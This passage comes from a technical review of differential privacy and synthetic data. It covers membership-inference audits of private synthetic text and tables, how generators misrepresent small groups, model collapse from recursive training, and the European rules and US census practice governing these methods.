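| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 83.3% | 0.4% |
| Diffusion | 82.6% | 12.7% |
| Dataset distillation | 80.4% | 0.2% |

At similar accuracy, the diffusion method exposed about 30 times as many of these images as DP-SGD and took far more computation. Only dataset distillation leaked less than DP-SGD, but it was less accurate and carries no privacy guarantee. The diffusion result depends on the generator redrawing private photographs with their wrong labels. When the generator worked from text prompts alone, the attack did little better than guessing.

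Zhao and Zhang also found that visual similarity is a poor guide to leakage. In knowledge distillation, one artificial image looked nothing like a private photograph, yet the teacher gave both almost identical scores for every class, and the student could learn the memorised label from the artificial image. Conversely, when one form of dataset distillation started from private photographs, the synthetic images visibly resembled the originals, but the attack found only 1.5% of members.

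### High-risk records in synthetic text

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, extended this kind of test to text. They used datasets of 604 to 5,102 records, drawn from hospital discharge summaries, social-media posts about drug side effects, financial news and European Union legal documents. They tested three generators: a small language model fine-tuned with DP-SGD, one that used prompts guided by noisy counts, and one that steered a fixed model with a noisy summary of the real texts.

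For each dataset, the researchers selected the most unusual texts, judged by a numerical representation of their content. They also selected random texts for comparison and, where possible, texts with rare combinations of labels. They generated 100 synthetic datasets per setting, about half from training data that included one selected text. The attacker could use 32 signals, such as shared phrases or similarity in meaning, and had one of three levels of background knowledge.

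The table gives the best AUC against the unusual texts when the generator was the fine-tuned language model.

| Dataset | No DP | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug side effects | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Financial news | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Legal documents | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

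Without DP, the best attack had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 on three of the four datasets and found 34% to 61% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. It was weaker on the discharge summaries, but its AUC there reached 0.77 for patients with at least eight recorded conditions. An attacker with only the synthetic text did almost as well as one with extra data or access to the generator.

With DP, Sun and colleagues report a best AUC of 0.55 to 0.65 and conclude that some leakage remains at every ε. The drop in AUC with DP is large and convincing, but the apparent remaining leakage may be mostly luck. They chose the best signal after seeing the results, and with about 50 members and 50 non-members, the AUC of random guessing typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.06, so the best of many guesses can easily reach 0.6. Real leakage should also shrink as privacy becomes stricter, but on three of the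 datasets the best AUC was higher at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 4. An attack whose signals were chosen without seeing the test results still reached an AUC of 0.76 to 0.79 without DP. With DP, it typically scored between 0.44 and 0.57, which is about chance.

### Whether a few records carry the remaining risk

Sun and colleagues also measured how the attack's signal varied between texts. For each text, they took its average score when it was in the training data and subtracted its average score when it was not. They then calculated the share of the sum of the positive differences that came from the top tenth of texts, which would be 10% if every text leaked equally. The median share was 40% under DP-SGD and 30% without DP.

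However, random variation alone would produce a similar share. If no text leaked anything and the differences followed a normal distribution around zero, the top tenth of texts would still hold about 44% of the sum of the positive differences. Each setting had only 19 to 36 texts with enough data, so the top tenth was two to four texts. Sun and colleagues call the increase under DP suggestive, not conclusive. The other two generators had concentrated scores even without DP.

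None of the five characteristics tested (length, unusual content, near-duplicates, rare phrases, and names or numbers) predicted which texts scored highest. Sun and colleagues infer that exposure depends on how the generator works, and that a data holder can't identify the people at risk in advance. But Meeus and colleagues could predict exposure in tables from a record's distance to its neighbours. The two findings are compatible if the differences in score between texts under DP are largely noise, which no characteristic can predict. The samples were also too small to detect a weak relationship.

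A more direct test pooled unusual and random texts and compared both with the same non-members. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the attack found 50% of the unusual members and 12% of the random ones for legal documents without DP. For posts about side effects at ε = 4, it found 7% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AUC was still 0.13 higher for the unusual posts, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.24. DP had removed most of the danger, but unusual posts may still have been more exposed than random ones. The researchers chose both cases because earlier tests had shown a difference, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

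### Why unequal exposure does not break the guarantee

DP limits the risk to every record but does not make the risks equal. When δ is negligible, the limit given earlier for correct guesses from even odds, 1/(1 + e^−ε), is also the highest AUC that any membership attack can achieve. It is 0.62 at ε = 0.5, 0.73 at ε = 1, and 0.98 at ε = 4. At ε = 4, an attack may therefore have an AUC of 0.53 on one record and 0.66 on another, both well below the limit. Sun and colleagues' highest AUC at ε = 0.5 was 0.65, slightly above 0.62, but their game replaces one record with another, which doubles the effective ε and raises the limit to 0.73.

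Typical records usually get more protection than ε guarantees. DP-SGD adds enough noise to hide a record whose gradient is as long as the clipping norm. A record with a gradient a tenth as long moves the summed gradient a tenth as far, so the noise hides it much better. Unusual records have longer gradients, so their protection is closer to the guaranteed minimum.

### Who gets the protection

*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that DP-SGD can leave some groups more exposed than others. To measure the difference, the study trained hundreds of models, each on a random selection of the records, and set a separate attack threshold for each record. It defined a record's risk as twice the attack's accuracy, minus one, then averaged the risk within each group and subtracted the lowest group average from the highest.

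On MNIST, where the groups were the ten digits, this gap was 4.9 percentage points without privacy and 3.5 with DP-SGD at ε = 10. It also shrank on Adult, on a dataset of law students and on photographs of faces. Under a simpler attack that used a single threshold for all records, the MNIST gap instead rose slightly, from 2.5 to 2.6 points. Average-case tests like this one can therefore be wrong even about the direction of the change.

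Sun and colleagues conclude that DP removes less leakage from unusual records than from random ones. Their results at ε = 4 support this for discharge summaries and posts about side effects, but not for legal documents. With DP, the AUC of a release-only attack on legal documents fell from 0.80 to 0.59 for unusual texts and from 0.67 to 0.55 for random ones, so the unusual texts gained more protection but remained more exposed. The people whose accuracy suffers most may therefore gain a lot of privacy protection and still be easier to detect than everyone else.

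Yang and colleagues found that groups with more influence on training were more exposed. Their remedy, DP-SGD-S, gives those groups a lower clipping norm. On MNIST, it reduced the gap in risk between groups from 3.5 to 2.9 points, but accuracy fell from 94.5% to 92.6%. On Adult, it reduced the gap from 0.27 to 0.16 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, apply a similar idea to individual records. They use a tenth of the privacy budget to estimate how rare each record is, then give rare records less weight when fitting the generator. For a generator fitted to weighted averages with Gaussian noise, the limit on a record's privacy loss in this second step is proportional to the record's weight.

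The measured benefit was small. On simulated data at ε = 4, attack advantage (here 2 × AUC − 1) for the most unusual tenth of records fell from 0.760 to 0.728. Results on three real datasets were mixed. Asiaee and colleagues warn that reducing the weight of outliers may make the synthetic data less accurate for minorities. They also chose how much to reduce that weight by checking performance on held-out records, and did not count that step in ε.

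Deleting the most exposed records can make others more vulnerable, so it is not a reliable alternative. Meeus and colleagues cite evidence of this from ordinary machine-learning models. Zhao and Zhang saw a related effect when they trained a model on a selected subset of photographs. Some photographs that had been safe in the full dataset became much easier to detect.

### When fairness methods increase exposure

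Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chang and Shokri, which found that fairness-aware algorithms can widen differences in leakage between groups. A likely reason is that these algorithms force a model to perform well on a small group's few examples, which it may memorise.

DP limits this effect but does not remove it. DP-IS-SGD, for instance, samples small groups more often. In the earlier example with 500 rare records among 10,000, it picks each rare record 19 times as often as each common one. By the rule of thumb for ε, a common record's privacy loss is about a nineteenth of a rare record's. The rare records keep the guarantee they would have under standard DP-SGD at the same ε, but the extra noise gives the common ones much stronger protection.

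Group-specific clipping can force a trainer to choose between better accuracy and lower exposure for the same group. DPSGD-F raises the clipping norm for groups with many long gradients so that the model can learn from them. DP-SGD-S lowers it for groups with a large influence so that the model reveals less about them. The two methods conflict when a group has both many long gradients and a large influence. Yang and colleagues report that DP-SGD-S did not correct existing unfairness in their tests, but it did not worsen the usual fairness measures either, so the conflict may be mild in practice.

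### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that information leaks if the test is sound, but a failed one shows only that one method did not work on the records tested, and a better method may succeed. Sun and colleagues ran their own attack and two earlier ones on the same synthetic posts about side effects, generated without DP. The earlier attacks had AUCs of 0.63 and 0.74, and theirs reached 0.80. An auditor who used only the weakest attack would have greatly underestimated the risk.

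Small tests can also miss considerable leakage. If an attack finds none of 50 members, it could still find up to 6% of members in a larger test, at the 95% confidence level. Data can also reveal sensitive information even when a membership attack fails. Stadler and colleagues found that an attacker could guess one Texas patient's race about as well whether or not the data included that patient's record, because other patients' records supplied the pattern.

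A DP guarantee covers attacks that nobody has tried, but only if the software implements it correctly. Attack tests can expose mistakes in the software, as they did with PrivBayes and PATE-GAN. If a test measures more leakage than the guarantee allows, either the software or the test is wrong. A result within the limit does not show that the software is correct.

When ε is large, differential privacy only weakly limits how well an attack can perform. At ε = 10, the limit allows an AUC above 0.9999, so a data holder who considers such a release safe is relying mainly on the failure of known attacks. Meeus and colleagues' attack on PrivBayes failed at ε = 1, but at ε = 10 it could identify some of the most isolated people.

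## How synthetic data misrepresents small groups

Synthetic records can protect people's privacy and still misrepresent them. If a hospital releases synthetic patient records in place of real ones, the generator's errors carry over into any case counts or models based on them, and these errors tend to be larger for small groups. The noise added for privacy is only one cause, and sometimes a minor one.

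### Three sources of error

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 40 belong to an immigrant community. A disease affects 30% of that community and 10% of everyone else, at every age.

The generator may be too simple to represent this difference. If it uses only a table of community by age and a table of age by disease, the synthetic data will show no link between community and disease among people of the same age. About 10% of community members in the synthetic data will have the disease, and collecting more records would not change this.

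A better generator also measures how disease rates differ by community, but it has only 40 patients from this one to learn from. By chance, the share of them with the disease will typically differ from 30% by about 7 percentage points. With 4,000 patients, the difference would be about 0.7 points.

Privacy noise adds a third error. Laplace noise at ε = 1 on a single count has a standard deviation of about 1.4 patients, which is 3.5% of a group of 40 but only 0.035% of a group of 4,000. For one count, this does less harm than chance does. But a full synthetic dataset needs many counts. The cells of one table can each use the whole privacy budget, because every patient falls into only one cell. Counts from different tables involve the same patients again, so they have to share it. If the hospital splits ε = 1 evenly over 100 such counts, the standard deviation of each rises to about 141, more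 than the group itself. (Gaussian noise grows more slowly with the number of counts, but at δ = 10⁻⁵ its standard deviation would still be about 50.)

*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studied these errors on artificial datasets of 40,000 records with six yes-or-no columns, one of which marked the group. When one group was cut from half of the records to a tenth, the synthetic data was less accurate for that group than for the other, even with little or no privacy noise. When the groups were equal in size but one had more complicated patterns, simple generators were usually less accurate for that group. Accuracy was worst for a group that was both smaller and more complicated.

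The errors also interact, because these generators select which columns to link. When one group was both small and complicated, AIM, a leading generator for tables, seemed to select links that suited the majority. When the groups were equal in size, AIM handled the more complicated one adequately without DP but not at ε = 1, so noise can distort the selection of links as well as the counts.

### How private generators change group sizes

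The most visible error is in the size of a group. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2022) compared PrivBayes, PATE-GAN and DP-WGAN, a generative adversarial network that uses DP-SGD. They found that stricter privacy changed group sizes in opposite directions, depending on the generator.

PrivBayes made groups more equal in size, probably because it sets negative noisy counts to zero. With the noise from the hospital example, a true count of 40 becomes about 74 on average, while a count of 4,000 stays at about 4,000. PATE-GAN usually made large groups larger and small ones smaller. When one sex made up less than 10% of the Adult income data, or less than 25% of a set of Texas hospital records, PATE-GAN produced hardly any records of that sex at nearly every ε. DP-WGAN roughly preserved the proportions of two groups at ε above 0.1, but did less well on shopping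 data with 20 classes.

Ganev and colleagues cut the number of 8s in MNIST to a tenth of the usual amount. PATE-GAN then generated no 8s, even without DP, so privacy noise cannot explain their absence. Generative adversarial networks such as PATE-GAN are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator stops producing some kinds of record. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that this can happen to minorities while overall quality scores still look satisfactory, and that diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, do not guarantee coverage of small groups either.

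More equal group sizes did not protect small groups from losing accuracy. Ganev and colleagues trained logistic regression on the synthetic data and tested it on real records. Small groups lost more accuracy than large ones, or lost it more erratically, whether the generator had enlarged or shrunk them. The extra records that PrivBayes creates for a small group come from noise and carry no information about its members. Large groups lost accuracy too, which Ganev and colleagues summarise as "everybody gets poorer", in contrast to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's earlier finding. On MNIST, some common digits that look like an 8, such as 2, 5 and 9, also lost more accuracy than the rest.

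PATE-GAN's synthetic records also showed a false link between sex and length of hospital stay at ε of 0.1 or below. Ganev and colleagues had balanced the original Texas records so that men and women were equally likely to stay for a week or more. Someone who analysed only the synthetic records might report a difference between men and women that does not exist.

### Errors that remain without privacy noise

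Andrey and colleagues also tested generators on nearly 490,000 records from the American Community Survey, covering Black and white residents of the five most populous US states. White people outnumbered Black people by about ten to one.

The generators all build tables from noisy counts, but they differ in how many links between columns they can represent. MST allows only links that form a tree, with no loops. PrivBayes allows more links as ε grows. AIM is the most flexible and selects step by step which small tables to measure.

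The researchers compared every two-way table, such as age by education, in the real and synthetic data. Their error measure is the share of records that would have to change cell for the two tables to match, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding cells. The figures are average percentages.

| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
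| AIM, ε = 1 | 2.86 | 3.03 | 8.60 | 8.80 |
| AIM, ε = 10 | 1.95 | 2.12 | 8.22 | 8.10 |
| AIM, no DP | 3.17 | 3.48 | 12.03 | 11.21 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1 | 5.72 | 5.81 | 16.12 | 14.99 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 5.30 | 5.15 | 14.05 | 13.28 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 7.85 | 7.19 | 16.32 | 16.59 |
| MST, no DP | 7.55 | 6.94 | 16.04 | 16.39 |

At ε = 1, AIM's error was about three times as large for Black women as for white men. Without differential privacy, the error was larger for both groups, at 11.21% for Black women and 3.17% for white men, so privacy noise is not the main cause of the gap.

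The AIM comparison is imperfect, however, because the version without DP, which Andrey and colleagues built themselves, differs from private AIM in more than noise. That version takes a fixed number of measurements, while private AIM can adjust the number as it runs, and it was less accurate than private AIM at ε = 10. MST gives clearer evidence, since removing its noise changed each group's error by at most 0.3 points. Its tree is too simple to describe how the groups differ and mostly reflects the white majority.

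Some of the gap is unavoidable, because even a perfect generator would produce random deviations about three times as large in a group with a tenth as many records. But these deviations can explain only a small part of the error for Black women, because a different way of using AIM without DP reduced that error to 3.16%.

Privacy noise adds little error here because even the smaller groups contain thousands of people. In a hospital with only 40 patients from a community, the noise could easily be the largest of the three errors.

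### What happens to classifiers

Less accurate synthetic data does not always produce a less accurate model. Andrey and colleagues trained decision-tree classifiers to predict income level on real and synthetic records, then tested both on real people. The table gives the AUC lost by training on synthetic records, in percentage points. GreedyBayes is a non-private relative of PrivBayes, and here it lets at most three other columns directly influence each column.

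| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 1 | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 1.36 | 1.60 | 2.41 | 1.80 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 7.93 | 10.35 | 8.03 | 9.95 |
| GreedyBayes, no DP | 5.42 | 3.89 | 6.14 | 4.55 |

Black people usually lost more than white people, but the order of the groups depended on the generator. With AIM, both Black groups lost more than both white groups. With MST, women lost more than men, and white women lost the most. With GreedyBayes, men lost more than women.

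The differences between groups are also smaller than in the two-way tables. With AIM at ε = 1, Black women's loss was 1.6 times white men's, while their table error was three times white men's. This is probably because a classifier needs only the patterns that help predict income, many of which are similar across groups. The same synthetic data could work fairly well for an income model and still mislead a researcher about Black women's lives. Andrey and colleagues therefore recommend judging synthetic data by its planned use, which is difficult when a single dataset is meant to serve every purpose.

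### A separate generator for each group

If a shared generator mostly learns the majority's patterns, one remedy is to fit a separate generator to each group. Andrey and colleagues use 1% of the privacy budget for noisy counts of the group sizes. Each group's generator can then use the full remaining 99%, because the groups do not overlap.

The table shows the effect on Black women's data when the generator is AIM. The first number in each cell is for the shared generator and the second for the separate one.

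| Measure | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in two-way tables (%) | 8.80 → 8.51 | 8.10 → 4.59 | 11.21 → 3.16 |
| Error in three-way tables (%) | 16.53 → 17.99 | 15.27 → 12.62 | 18.68 → 9.21 |
| Loss of AUC (points) | 1.91 → 2.71 | 1.27 → 0.75 | 1.48 → 0.82 |

Separate generators clearly helped both at ε = 10 and without DP. At ε = 1, they slightly improved two-way tables but made three-way tables and the classifier worse. Results for Black men at ε = 1 changed in the same directions.

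A generator trained on only one group cannot learn from other groups' data. If education is related to income in much the same way in every group, a shared generator can estimate the relationship from the full dataset. A separate generator has to estimate it from a small part of the data, where the same amount of noise distorts the estimate more. The privacy budget at which separate generators start to help therefore depends on how large the groups are and how much they differ.

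With MST, more accurate two-way tables for a group can accompany worse predictions, so checking only the tables can lead to choosing the worse version for that group. Without privacy noise, separate MST generators cut the error in Black men's two-way tables from 16.0% to 6.9% but raised their AUC loss from 8.0 to 16.2 points. Andrey and colleagues suggest that the separate generators missed some patterns that matter for predicting income.

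### Correcting unfair decisions afterwards

Many organisations receive synthetic data from someone else and cannot change the generator, but they can still try to make a model trained on the data fairer. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compared eight ways of doing this, mainly on synthetic data from AIM. The experiments used Adult, the Compas data on re-arrest, census records from Utah and an artificial dataset with built-in bias, at twelve privacy budgets from ε = 0.05 to ε = 20 and with 20 random seeds.

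Some methods change the training data, for example by giving more weight to certain combinations of group and outcome. Others add a fairness requirement to training. A third set leaves the model unchanged and changes its decisions. One of these, reject option classification, reverses decisions near the boundary when that favours the disadvantaged group. Another changes some decisions at random, with probabilities that bring error rates closer together across groups.

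Changing the decisions worked best. Angelozzi and Arcolezi scored each result on accuracy (or a related measure) and on fairness, measured by demographic parity or equal opportunity. In 72.8% of comparisons, the better of the two methods just described beat the best method that changed the data, and in 79.2% it beat the best method that changed training. Its average advantage was small, 0.02 and 0.03 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. Angelozzi and Arcolezi also picked the best method of each type after seeing the results, which a practitioner could not do.

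Their explanation is plausible, because a correction applied to the data or during training has to learn from noisy records, while one applied to decisions needs only a model whose scores are still somewhat informative. But the decision corrections also benefited from being tuned on real records that the DP guarantee did not cover, though the researchers report that the ranking stayed the same when they used private data for this step.

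Averaged over all the methods, the corrections reduced the equal opportunity gap by 11.9 percentage points and the demographic parity gap by 8.8, but widened the accuracy gap by 2.0. The benchmark covered only two groups at a time, so it did not measure the effects on small subgroups such as older Black women.

None of these methods restores the information the generator lost. In the hospital example, if the synthetic records don't show the community's high rate of disease, a correction could make the model flag more people in the community, but it wouldn't make the model better at telling which of them are ill. The correction would also be difficult to tune with so few records. Angelozzi and Arcolezi set aside 20% of records for this step, which would be eight people in a community of 40. With MST, accuracy stayed well below that of a fair model trained on real data, even when ε was large.

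### Rare facts in private synthetic text

Synthetic text can read well and still omit most of what made the original documents useful. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *ContinuousBench*, tested this with facts that the language model could not already have known. One collection of about 200,000 documents described invented creatures, and another of about the same size contained recent news. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3, a four-billion-parameter language model, to write synthetic versions of the documents, trained a fresh copy of the model on those versions, and asked it questions.

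| Training text | Creatures, facts in about 200 documents | News, facts in at least 200 documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Real | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic, no DP | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Non-private synthetic text preserved nearly all the common facts. Private text lost most of them even at ε = 100, which guarantees almost no privacy. At ε = 10, the model answered fewer questions about the news than it had with no training. In the news collection, private text began to help only when about 600 documents supported a fact.

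MAUVE, a popular measure of text quality, barely revealed the problem. It compares the overall distributions of real and synthetic text, and it fell only from 0.83 to 0.73 for the creatures at ε = 10. The generator had learned the style and topics of the documents but few of their facts.

As with the rare facts that Ramesh and colleagues studied, the definition of DP does not require this loss. When Liu and colleagues trained the model privately on the real documents instead of synthetic text, accuracy was only slightly better, so most of the loss occurs during training with DP-SGD. They suggest that names and numbers produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks. A generator that selects texts using noisy counts, and needs no private training, did no better because it can only choose among texts the model can already produce.

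Privacy makes less difference for facts found in a single document, because the model learns few of them even without it. The model answered 5.0% of questions about such facts after training on real text, 2.1% after non-private synthetic text and 0.8% after private synthetic text.

Some systems leave out rare content on purpose. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) describes a generator that keeps its output away from texts with few similar neighbours. The synthetic data covered 77% to 86% of the originals in a collection where 20% of texts had few similar neighbours, but only 3% or 4% in one where 90% did, even without privacy noise. The paper's main results count only the frequent texts, and only the appendix shows how much is missing.

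*Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) found that private synthetic documents for a medical question-answering system also failed on rare diseases that appeared in at most 30 documents. The paper calls this an inherent trade-off, because a correct answer would reveal that patients with the disease exist. That is a good argument for a disease with one or two patients but a much weaker one for a disease with 30, because the definition of DP permits learning about a group of that size even at ε = 1.

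Synthetic text can increase coverage of rare cases if it draws on information from outside the training data. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports that real case reports covered only 3.5% of diseases affecting fewer than one person in a million. Adding artificial cases raised coverage to 32.84% and improved diagnostic accuracy for these diseases by 7.32%. The artificial cases drew on Orphanet, a reference database of rare diseases, so they could describe conditions that no patient in the training data had. A generator fitted only to a hospital's own records lacks this outside information.

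### Repeated training on generated data

Losses can grow if people train a new generator on the output of an old one, which researchers call model collapse. Even if a generator reproduces the frequency of every kind of record perfectly, and each round produces as many records as the last, a kind with one record has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round because the generator may not happen to draw it. A kind that disappears cannot return, so the chance of losing it rises to 73% within five rounds. The five-round chance is 39% for a kind with three records and close to zero for one with 40.

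Real generators also make errors, which speed up the loss of extreme values. *ForTIFAI* (2025) illustrates this by repeatedly fitting a normal distribution to samples from the previous fit. Extreme values gradually vanish, and do so much faster when random noise disturbs each estimate. The example doesn't involve privacy, but differential privacy also adds noise to estimates.

Collapse can be avoided. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work showing that it depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data kept and the number of records in each round. Several studies summarised in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) found that keeping earlier real and synthetic data prevents complete collapse. However, a privacy policy may forbid keeping real data, and researchers who receive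 only synthetic records have no real data to keep.

Bias may also grow when a model is repeatedly trained on its own output. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model, without DP, on 27,752 short biographies from 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated this for five rounds. At each stage they measured how often the model recognised the professions of men and women in real biographies. The typical gap between the sexes rose from 13.2 to 19.4 points. For nurses, the gap disadvantaged men and grew from 9 to 43 points.

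Perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 over the same rounds, which Proskurina and colleagues take as a sign that bias can grow unnoticed. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so it may have improved only because the text had become more predictable. Scores on a general knowledge test did fall, from 42% to 32%, but they had barely changed after the first round, when the gender gap was already 2.7 points wider.

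The gap did not widen steadily in every version of the experiment. When the model wrote biographies from a few examples instead of continuing real opening words, the gap peaked at 18.8 points in the second round and returned to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model scored no better than guessing on the knowledge test, so the narrower gap does not indicate recovery. Results for single professions also varied sharply. For fashion models, the gap went from 21 points against men to 24 points against women in one round. The gap still rose, to between 17.9 and 18.9 points, when each round restarted from the original model and used only the new text.

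Filtering synthetic data is a common safeguard, but it can remove the cases it should protect. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider hospitals that cannot pool their records, so each keeps only synthetic records that resemble those of its own patients. If a disease is absent from a hospital's own data, the filter treats synthetic records of it as errors and deletes them. They prove that this speeds up model collapse. Comparing the synthetic records with a summary built from several hospitals' data reduced the loss of diversity without any hospital sharing its raw records. However, the summary still depends on real patients' data, so it would need its own privacy budget before the filtered data could have a DP guarantee.

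## Laws, standards and the US census: what happens when privacy methods are required

European privacy law sets an outcome that AI models must meet and lets developers choose the method. Official guidance in the United States, Britain and Singapore recommends methods without requiring them. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce issued a binding order that bans two federal statistical agencies from using one privacy method, adding noise to the figures they publish.

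### What European law asks of a trained model

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data but not anonymous information. A developer who can show that a model is anonymous therefore avoids many duties when running it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, set out the test for anonymity in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). For every person in the training data, there must be only an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries. The authorities must consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

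The EDPB mentions differential privacy in its opinion only as an example of a technique that counts in the developer's favour. It sets no value for ε, and using or omitting the technique does not by itself determine whether a model is anonymous. Authorities may expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use. The EDPB also treats a passed attack test as evidence of resistance to that attack only.

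There is no agreed value of ε at which a risk counts as "insignificant". At ε = 8, including a patient's record in the training data can raise the probability of an outcome from one in a million to at most 0.3%. An authority might accept that risk of an attacker extracting a long clinical note. But the same guarantee could still let an attacker be almost certain whether the patient was in the training data, so whether ε = 8 is low enough depends on which attack the authority has in mind.

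The test applies to every person, so a low average risk is not enough. This benefits people with unusual records, but the EDPB's list of evidence includes nothing about accuracy for small groups. A clinic could pass the test by adding so much noise that its model learns nothing about a minority, and another law, on discrimination or medical devices, would have to address the problem.

Guidance elsewhere is voluntary. NIST's guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees, SP 800-226, explain how to judge a supplier's claim, including whether the guarantee covers a record or a person. They warn that noise distorts results more for small groups, but they set no upper limit on ε. The UK Information Commissioner's Office suggests that organisations consider both differential privacy and synthetic data. In 2024, Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission proposed a guide to synthetic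 data that recommends assessing re-identification risk before release.

### The conflict over group labels

A tester has to know who belongs to a small group to find out whether a model fails it. The GDPR restricts the use of many of the attributes that define such groups. Its "special categories" include race, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and health, but not sex or age.

Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act used to provide an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, such as some medical and hiring software. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader exception in a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and the providers and users of other AI systems and models.

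The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Most duties for high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Lawmakers made the exception available earlier so that providers can look for bias before those duties begin.

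Before an organisation may use real sensitive records, the AI Act requires it to show that it cannot correct bias effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". The organisation must also record why it needed the records, protect them, restrict access, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

That condition is hard to apply to small groups, because synthetic data often misrepresents them. At the hospital where a disease affects 30% of an immigrant community and 10% of everyone else, the generator might give the community a rate of 10%. A model that misses most of the community's cases could then look accurate on the synthetic records. Comparing those records with the real ones could expose the error, but the hospital may not use the real records until it has shown that the synthetic ones are inadequate.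 It could argue from the group's size or from published tests on similar data, but the regulation does not make clear how much evidence is enough.

Two other conditions also make it harder to check for bias against small groups. A clinic with a dozen patients from a community cannot use this exception to combine their records with other clinics' records, even if no clinic has enough cases to test a model alone. And if the clinic deletes the labels after one correction, it can't easily check whether retraining has brought the bias back. Outside the high-risk rules, Article 4a permits bias checks but does not require them.

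National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended limiting the exception to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) stresses the harm that biased AI can do to people with disabilities. A disabled patient can be harmed both by a leaked diagnosis and by a model that gets the diagnosis wrong.

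### Why the 2020 census used differential privacy

The 2020 US census is the main official deployment of differential privacy. The Census Bureau used it to protect published statistics and trained no predictive model, so clipping was not involved, but the census was a public test of how noise affects small groups.

Federal law requires the Census Bureau to keep answers confidential. The Bureau's *Decennial Census of Population and Housing Disclosure Avoidance* dates the use of small random changes to the 1990 census. One older method, swapping, exchanges records between households in different places. *Big news on disclosure avoidance* (Mather, 2026) cites the Bureau's finding that such methods were not designed to withstand reconstruction.

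Reconstruction treats published tables as equations and solves them for individual records. If tables for one block show three residents with a mean age of 30, a median age of 24 and a youngest resident aged 20, the ages must add up to 90, so the oldest is 46. Bureau researchers applied this method to the 2010 tables and reconstructed a record for each of the 308.7 million residents. They reported that 46% matched the confidential data exactly on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They linked the records to commercial data and confirmed the identities of about 52 million people. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that chance alone would produce many of the matches.

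The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* explains that the Bureau could have responded by publishing far less detail in 2020. The Bureau instead chose a method that quantifies the risk, which allowed it to publish more detailed tables and be more open about how the protection affected their quality. It announced the decision in December 2018, during the first Trump administration, according to Columbia Gorge News.

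The software added noise to counts at every level from the nation down to the block, then adjusted the results so that no count was negative and the levels agreed with each other. State population totals stayed exact, so noise could not move seats in Congress from one state to another. For the data used to draw electoral districts, ε was 19.61. This makes e^ε more than 300 million, so the worst-case guarantee for the whole release offers almost no protection. Each count used only a small part of the total ε, so the practical protection is stronger than the total implies, but readers cannot determine its strength from the published ε.

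### Errors for small places, and their effect on funding

*The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined trial versions of the data and found that the privacy method systematically undercounted voting precincts with a mixed racial or political make-up. Mueller and Santos-Lozada (2022), also using trial data, found larger discrepancies for rural and non-white populations. The Bureau raised ε from 12.2 in a trial version to 19.61 in the final one, so these studies probably overstate the errors in the published figures.

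One of the Bureau's accuracy targets required that, in places with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group be within 5 percentage points of its original value at least 95% of the time. This protects accuracy for smaller groups only indirectly. An error of 5 points is small for a group that makes up 80% of a town, but it could more than double the reported share of a group that makes up 4%.

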